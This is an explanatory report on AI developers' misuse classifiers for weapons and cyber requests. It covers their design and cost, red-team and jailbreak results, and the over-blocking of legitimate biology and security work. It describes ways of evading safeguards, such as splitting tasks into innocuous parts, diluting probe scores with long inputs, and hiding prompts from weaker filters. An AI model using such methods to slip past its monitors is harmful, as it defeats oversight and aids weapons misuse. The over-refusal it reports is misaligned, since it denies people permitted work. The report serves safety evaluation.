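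Another reason to use probes, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its text. But Kramár and colleagues found that their improved probes did little against attackers who kept adapting. Probes are also less portable than ordinary classifiers. Activations differ between models, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model it wants to protect.

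### What the classifiers cost

The 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026, Anthropic compared four designs, using its own version of the separate input and output classifiers as the baseline:

| Design | Computing cost (baseline = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
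| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Most of the last step's saving follows from the cascade calculation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself, so the total is about 0.055 on the scale where the earlier cascade used 0.43. This is almost an eightfold saving, which agrees with the table. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

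The evidence that probes and cascades save computing power is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce false positives. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the 0.05% flag rate with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points. But the earlier figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Anthropic tested the separate classifiers again in 2026, they refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The probe-based design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

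The 0.05% figure comes from a test in which the classifiers scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking any of it. It applies only to classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier with a wider safety margin, or one for a more common subject such as computer security, could flag far more traffic even with the same architecture.

### The same design for cyber

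SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that Anthropic used the two-stage design for cyber requests when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic kept the design for Fable 5.1. As in the biological system, the final decision uses both the probe's and the classifier's results.

However, the two probes look for different things. Anthropic designed the first stage of its weapons classifiers to detect attempts to get harmful answers. In Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, the cyber probe sends anything that seems at all related to cyber to the second stage. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harmful intent, so this approach may miss fewer attacks, but it also sends more ordinary security work to the second stage. When the first stage costs almost nothing to run, nearly all the cost comes from the second, so a probe that passes on 15% of traffic makes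 the system about three times as expensive as one that passes on 5%.

Anthropic also built the initial training data differently. It collected cyber exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, instead of generating everything from a constitution. Over several rounds, it then used automated red-teamers to attack the classifiers and added their attacks to the training data.

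What the classifiers block depends partly on the kind of code the model is examining. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that its developers write and edit. The classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the version users normally receive. Anthropic considers searches of compiled programs more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code, but accepts that some of these searches are innocent.

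### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its second stage works differently. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether each message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This classifier combines a newer method that reads the model's activations with an updated version of OpenAI's older topic classifier. If either flags the message, it goes to the second stage.

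The second stage is a language model that OpenAI has trained to reason about safety rules. It assigns the answer to a category in a detailed list of threats, and the system blocks the answer if the category is high-risk. This model probably costs more to run per exchange than one that produces only a score, but the categories make it easier to apply different rules to different users. For instance, vetted security researchers can get help with some dual-use work that the system blocks for everyone else.

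For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a faster check that runs while Astra is answering. If the activations suggest that Astra is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the text while the reasoning model reviews the conversation. It then blocks the answer or lets the text continue. A false positive from the faster check only makes the user wait briefly, provided that the reasoning model decides correctly, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold for a pause than it could for an immediate block.

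OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards by account. For users it considers high-risk, it applies a stricter version of Astra's refusal training and lets the monitoring system read more of the surrounding conversation. This uses information that a classifier can't get from a single exchange, such as a history of suspicious requests. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its biological classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. Anthropic combines its probe with a classifier for a similar reason.

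### Google's version and the problem of long inputs

Google's general documents only outline its safeguards. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) mentions safety filters and extra instructions that the model receives under certain conditions. Kramár and colleagues give much more detail. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes Google later deployed on Gemini. But the experiments cover an older model, so they don't establish exactly what protects Gemini 4.

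Google's cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the request goes through. If it is above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack without further checks. A language model decides only the cases in between. Anthropic, by contrast, sends every exchange above its single threshold to the second stage. Google's method saves money on the clearest attacks, but it relies on the probe never scoring a harmless request above the upper threshold.

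| | First stage | Second stage | When the second stage runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 cyber | Probe that detects cyber-related traffic | Trained classifier, combined with the probe's verdict | Whenever the probe flags an exchange |
| OpenAI, Astra | Topic classifiers, some of which read activations | Language model that reasons about a list of threats | Whenever any topic classifier flags a message |
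| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe that detects cyberattack requests | Language model with a prompt describing what to detect | Only when the probe is unsure |

Kramár and colleagues found that their best probe made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When the cascade passed about 8% of requests from the probe to Gemini, it made fewer errors than either system alone, although that comparison was highly uncertain. A cheaper setting still outperformed Gemini at about one-fiftieth of its cost, which implies that the probe passed on only about 2% of requests.

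These probes read only the request, which may contain an entire codebase or a long document with only a short harmful passage. A simple probe can miss that passage because it averages its scores over the whole input. If 20 tokens out of 10,000 score 10 and the rest score −2, the average is about −1.98, and the probe classifies the request as harmless. Anthropic's token-by-token system partly avoids this problem.

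Taking the highest score anywhere in the input would catch that passage, but it would bring back the problem of misleading single tokens. One of the new probes therefore averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Anthropic's method is similar in effect because it averages over a short stretch of text and acts the first time the average crosses the threshold. Another new probe calculates several scores for each token and adds up the highest value each score reaches in the input.

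The researchers trained the probes on short inputs and relied on the new designs to handle long ones, because training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results. This solved much of the length problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, Google's AI system for improving computer programs, to search for better probes, and it found one that outperformed the standard designs.

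## How much do classifiers block, and how often are they beaten?

The best classifiers stop nearly everyone who asks plainly for dangerous help and most attacks that reuse well-known jailbreaks, but skilled testers can still beat them. In mid-2026, British government experts found universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours.

### Plain requests

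The simplest measure of a classifier is its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it flags. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers "fully saturate" its recall test, meaning they flagged essentially every harmful example. This fits the finding that Fable 5.1, with blocking on, performs about as well on cyber tasks as the older Opus 4.8. But once a classifier flags every example, the test can't measure further improvement, and it doesn't show whether the classifier would catch harmful requests unlike those examples.

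Anthropic also tested whether its classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Fable 5.1's rules forbid. Anthropic used probes to pick the requests from real traffic, and a language model graded them. Anthropic names only Sonnet 5, another Claude model, as missing some of these searches. But the test may leave out harmful requests that the probes failed to detect.

OpenAI reports lower recall on a deliberately difficult test in its GPT-5.6 system card. The test includes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic exchanges.

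| Share of high-risk examples flagged | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the request | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| From the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts an exchange as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, both would miss about 5% of the cyber examples (0.251 × 0.202). The system missed 19.4%, so the two checks mostly miss the same exchanges. Checking the request as well as the answer raised recall on the cyber examples by less than one percentage point.

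These figures leave out the model's own refusals, which stop some of what the classifiers miss. In OpenAI's test of severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time without classifiers, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic found a similar decline. Without its production safeguards, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Newer models don't necessarily refuse more, so developers can't count on better training to make up for weak classifiers.

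A recall of 80.6% might still be enough to stop a long attack, since OpenAI expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens or hundreds of turns. If an attacker needed just five forbidden answers and the system missed each request independently, all five would get through about 0.03% of the time (0.194⁵). But the misses aren't independent, because wording that gets past a classifier once will often do so again. Recall on plain requests doesn't measure how hard such wording is to find.

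The best comparison between companies is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit research group FAR.AI. Before trying any jailbreaks, the researchers sent four models 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They sent each request ten times, to imitate someone who keeps asking, and counted a model as complying if any of the ten answers gave detailed harmful help. They also recorded how often each company's system rejected a request before the model started to answer.

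| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Biology requests rejected before an answer | Cyber requests rejected before an answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 90% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 82% | 0% |

The percentages are averages over two sets of requests of equal size. All 15 requests that Grok 4.5 answered came from the more technical set, whose requests didn't state a harmful purpose.

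Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as Fable 5 against plain requests, even though nothing rejected cyber requests in advance and it relied on the model's training and any later checks. The difference between the two systems became obvious only when FAR.AI used jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's tests with paid attackers

In Anthropic's first jailbreak contest, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its classifiers. The company then tested an updated version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and reported in 2025 that the classifiers had reduced the prompts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 of the prompts still worked, and a fixed list of prompts can't adjust to the classifier as a human attacker would.

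Anthropic therefore returned to paid red-teamers to compare its old design with the newer ones. The red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

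| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The people who found the four complete jailbreaks of the oldest design estimated that each took an average of 27 hours. The only complete jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a complete jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

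The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer designs. If the final design were as easy to beat as the cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the oldest design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on the oldest, since the three together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate.

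The tests also differed in which models the classifiers protected, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments before it tested the cascade. The effort behind each attempt also varies, because some attackers send many careless prompts and others send a few careful ones.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the cascade also depends on who was attacking. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme tests only what its participants can do within its rules, and a well-funded group may be able to do much more.

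For cyber misuse, Anthropic measures whether an attacker can complete a task, because a convincing answer may not lead to a working attack. In one internal test, a model trained without refusals acts as the attacker. It can make up to 400 calls to the protected model and is told which requests the safeguards blocked. Software then checks whether the attacker has achieved a goal, such as running ransomware in a sealed-off environment. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5.

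Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards as well:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It had some partial successes, nearly all of them by splitting tasks into harmless-looking parts.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
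- Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploits in 24 scenarios. In a separate test it got useful information on none of 100 harmful questions and on 2 of 100 dual-use questions.

These results are encouraging, but 74 hours isn't very long. One of the paid red-teamers needed 100 hours to beat Anthropic's exchange classifier completely, so a 74-hour search would have missed that universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The tests also came before Anthropic released its 5.2 models in November.

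### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards with expert attackers who adapt to what they see. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was almost as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

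However, the time needed to break safeguards had increased. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

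That number comes from one pair of models in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. A company may build a classifier for one kind of misuse and rely on the model's own refusals for the others.

More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect fit). It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

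In 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including requests in long conversations with agents (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same account). OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was better.

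OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily before release. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a public test in which models reproduce known software flaws. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10% of the tasks using this jailbreak, and none after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

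The zero applies only to that attack. AISI also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let an agent complete long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak AISI reported before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the exact rules, the reasoning of the model that enforces them, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. An outsider would have to guess why a request failed, and might lose an account while guessing. Most attackers would therefore probably need longer than the few hours AISI took. But AISI is one team working for a limited time, and a popular model may have many attackers who share what they find.

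### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 study tested every model with the same attacks, which makes it the best evidence on how companies differ. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

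| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Choosing techniques well raised the share of attacks that became universal jailbreaks against the two weaker systems, from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since the two sets of attacks succeeded in much the same domains. An attacker with some experience would therefore probably spend less than the table shows.

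The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but they aren't market prices. The $58 is the total spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it counts slight variations of one idea as separate jailbreaks. The researchers' second estimate adjusts for near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. This raised the figure for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5 from $24 to $206 but didn't change the ranking of the models.

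In FAR.AI's technical report on its AI Security Leaderboard, a jailbreak needed to work in only one of the five domains tested to count, and none of the attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain.

Biology was the only domain in which random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no universal jailbreak. In the tests with plain requests, Google's and OpenAI's systems both rejected most biology requests in advance, but no cyber requests. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that separate classifiers prevented a universal jailbreak in biology. Other safeguards can work too, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack even though OpenAI's system rejected very few plain chemical requests in advance.

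Grading errors could also explain the biology result. FAR.AI's red teamers checked 600 responses and found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders miss a third of successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests will appear to work on only 60%, below the 75% cut-off. The error rate probably varies between attacks, but the missed successes make the finding of zero universal biology jailbreaks less reassuring.

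Grading errors are unlikely to explain the difference between companies. The human reviewers also checked 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two better-defended companies, and found no successful jailbreaks. The gap is also far too large for grading errors to explain, at hundreds of universal jailbreaks versus none.

A new version of a model may fix one weakness without fixing the rest. The expert attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues argue that developers could fix the weaknesses they found with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

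### What "none found" means

A result of zero limits how common successful attacks are likely to be among those the researchers could have chosen, but it can't rule out a universal jailbreak. If a fraction p of those attacks works, the chance that 1,000 random choices all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's result therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

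But FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million different attacks, so the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 (0.3%) that work. The 500 expert attacks make it less likely that so many exist, but they can't be included in the same calculation because they weren't a random sample.

FAR.AI used the rule of three to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either model would cost more than about $14,000. This is best understood as a lower limit on the average cost, so some attackers could succeed for much less. If 0.3% of attacks worked, an attacker choosing at random would need about 330 tries on average, but would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked within the first 100.

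The limit also applies only to the kind of attack that FAR.AI sampled. The researchers left out all attacks that repeatedly adjust to the target's responses, which are often more powerful. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, even though AISI had already developed one in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test, but AISI's later success against GPT-5.6 suggests that skilled attackers could have found another.

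FAR.AI's and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are therefore compatible. Someone who copies techniques from public forums will probably fail against GPT-5.6 Sol, but a skilled team that keeps adapting may succeed within hours, at least if it can see how the safeguards respond. When Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in July, even someone copying public techniques had a good chance of succeeding.

### Do jailbroken models still give good answers?

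A complicated jailbreak can distract the model and make its answers worse. Researchers call this effect the jailbreak tax, and it once gave defenders another reason for hope. Anthropic measured it on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

Jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models much less than that of weaker ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology and science questions in place of dangerous ones. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 7.7%. On four of the five tests, Opus 4.6 did about as well under a typical jailbreak as the previous version, Opus 4.5,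 did without one.

The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. With only five tests, this pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds, a jailbreak is least likely to spoil a simple factual answer.

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance by about 40% on average. But the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to do long cyber tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. AISI also found that its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 seemed to preserve the model's cyber ability. The average loss matters less than the smallest loss among jailbreaks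 that work, because an attacker can choose the one that reduces the model's performance least.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average doesn't describe the answers a successful attacker would get. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also reported in May 2026 that an automated search evaded the company's deployed biology classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model. They recommend that developers stop relying on jailbroken models giving worse answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

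Anthropic has since broadened and retrained its biology classifier for the Fable models, but the published tests don't show whether the new version would resist a similar search. FAR.AI's comparison left out attacks that adapt to the target, and the outside tests of Fable 5.1 described above covered cyber rather than biology.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Developers can fix individual jailbreaks, but a mathematical result from 2025 suggests that some filters can never be completely reliable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball and colleagues, proves that for some language models, an attacker can easily create harmful prompts that no filter using less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

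The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography that some puzzles can't be solved without a certain amount of computation. The main model can do enough computation to recover the meaning of a prompt hidden in such a puzzle, but the filter, which uses less computation, can't. Ball and colleagues also described a setting in which no efficient filter can reliably check the model's answers.

The theorem shows that vulnerable models exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT is one of them or estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. It also concerns filters that run outside the model. A probe uses the main model's own calculations, so it may detect a meaning that a small separate classifier would have to work out for itself. This is a theoretical reason to use probes, in addition to the fact that they need little compute, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will recognise the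 harm.

A more powerful filter would avoid the main assumption, but running one on every exchange could take as much compute as running the model. A developer could instead set a weaker filter to block anything that resembles the dangerous prompts, but if the filter can't distinguish them from harmless prompts, it will block the harmless ones too.

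## Why do classifiers also block legitimate work?

A classifier has access to a request but not to the purpose behind it. A hospital's security engineer and an extortionist may paste in the same login code and ask what is wrong with it. The classifier will give both requests the same score, however well the developer trains it. Users could explain why they want the answer, but an attacker can simply lie. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

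Some blocks of legitimate work are mistakes, which a developer can reduce with better training data. Others are deliberate, because the developer considers that kind of work too dangerous to allow for everyone. A more accurate classifier would block this work more reliably, so to let legitimate users do it, the developer has to change the rule or find out who the users are.

### Where developers draw the line

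In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a guide covering its Opus and Sonnet models, separates prohibited work such as writing ransomware, which has almost no defensive use, from high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting a flaw. The safeguards block both by default, but Anthropic lifts some of the dual-use blocks for vetted users.

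Fable 5's classifiers were stricter when the model came out in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they blocked both clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws, which is a large part of defenders' normal work.

In September, Anthropic relaxed the rule for searches of source code but not of compiled programs. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests for exploits and for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) also still go to an Opus model. The new rule makes sense if the strongest models help most with exploitation, as Anthropic's own tests suggest. But it still hinders some defenders, who may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

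Legitimate work is harder to separate from misuse in biology, where researchers sometimes have to grow or isolate the dangerous material itself. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A rule against growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have stopped both.

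For a long time, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it widened the block to most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks, such as predicting whether an altered virus shell would assemble. A narrow list works best against someone who asks openly about a known weapon, and is much weaker against trained scientists whose questions look like normal research. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which finds that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

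Anthropic also used a broad block so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists therefore bore much of the burden of giving everyone else earlier access.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the block. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gives health professionals more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change did little for the researchers who probably had the most use for a stronger model.

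### The safety margin

Anthropic also blocks requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a well-disguised harmful request scores 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 blocks that request, but also every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Those harmless requests are the safety margin. Anthropic says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

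A wide margin also limits what some jailbreaks achieve. A jailbreak that shifts the classifier's score only slightly may release nothing except answers from the margin, which were probably harmless.

The right margin depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a lower threshold would catch two more harmful exchanges and block 10,000 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful exchange matters more than avoiding 5,000 unnecessary blocks. That trade-off may be reasonable in biology, where the worst case is a very large number of deaths and a weaker model can still answer many of the blocked questions. It is harder to justify interrupting thousands of programmers to prevent one minor intrusion.

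### Why most blocks can be wrong

Imagine 10 million exchanges, of which only 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags a small share of the rest. The inputs are invented, but they show how much depends on that share:

| | Wrongly flags 0.05% | Wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
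| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.09% |

About one block in 54 is correct at the lower error rate, and about one in 1,050 at the higher rate. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct blocks at the lower error rate only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

The classifier in the first column is still useful because it blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and allows 99.95% of the harmless ones. But a single block is very weak evidence against a user, and a company that closed accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent people.

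The error rate in the table is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags. To measure it, someone has to decide which exchanges were harmless. A flag rate is easier to measure because it is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. The two rates are almost equal when harmful exchanges are very rare. If 1% of exchanges were harmful, the same classifier would flag about 1% of all exchanges, even though its false-positive rate was still 0.05%.

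### What the published figures count

Anthropic has published several figures on how often its classifiers intervene, and they use different units:

| Figure | What it counts | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Share of a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the 2026 weapons classifier flagged, without blocking it | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Under 5% | Share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback, at launch | Cyber, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities |
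| About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks on Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, after the August update | Biology |
| About 60% fewer | Interventions per session in Claude Code, Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 | Cyber |

A session may contain many exchanges, which could explain part of the 100-fold gap between the session figure and the 0.05%. If each exchange had an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, a session of 50 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects. The session figure is an average, and rates differed widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never trigger a fallback, while a biologist at launch would have triggered one in almost any session about work.

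In August, Anthropic said that biology fallbacks as a whole fell by 85% during testing. In September, it applied the 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under either description, a virologist whose requests Anthropic blocks on purpose may have noticed no improvement.

Anthropic also describes the 60% as both a fall in false positives and a fall in interventions per session, which are different measures because some interventions are correct. Part of the improvement came from allowing searches for flaws rather than from a more accurate classifier. The starting point may also have been unusually high, because the classifier that Anthropic added after Fable 5's suspension in June flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Some of the later reduction may only have reversed that increase.

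Test scores give a rough idea of how much performance users lose to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming by agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though they are the same model. The safeguards probably explain much of the difference, because Opus 4.8 completed the cyber tasks that they flagged. Anthropic may mean to block some of those tasks, so part of the gap may come from the safeguards working as intended.

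### Complaints from users

Programmers were complaining about cyber blocks before Fable 5 came out. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings in git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and getting an error message about forbidden cyber content. Nothing about the question suggests an attack, so the block looks like a simple mistake.

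Other blocks follow from the rules. A security writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help analyse a piece of malware and received a policy block with a link to Anthropic's programme for verified professionals. Defenders analyse malware to learn what it has done, but the same analysis could help someone copy it.

In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, someone building security software complained that most of their prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic told them to apply for approval through Cursor, but they couldn't find a way to do so. They were then told on the forum that verification was in progress and would reach Enterprise customers first.

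Fable 5's wider margin brought more complaints. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had acknowledged the safeguards were too stringent, and that the company was working to reduce false positives in biological research. Individual complaints can't show how common the problem was, but the company's admission suggests it went beyond a few isolated cases.

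*anthropic please dont ruin bio* (2026) summarises a biologist's broader case against limits on AI in biology. The biologist argues that all technology is dual use, so Anthropic has to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. They think slow experiments hold biology back far more than a shortage of thinking does, and that a model that can't speed up experiments adds little danger. They also expect Anthropic's warnings to lead to government restrictions on legitimate researchers.

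The argument that slow experiments are the main obstacle fits the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial. If it is right, researchers also lose less when a classifier blocks the model. But Anthropic's own results suggest that the loss can be substantial. The company reports that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein experts. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets bound to them in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. This work is molecular design, one of the subjects that Anthropic still blocks for Fable's ordinary users.

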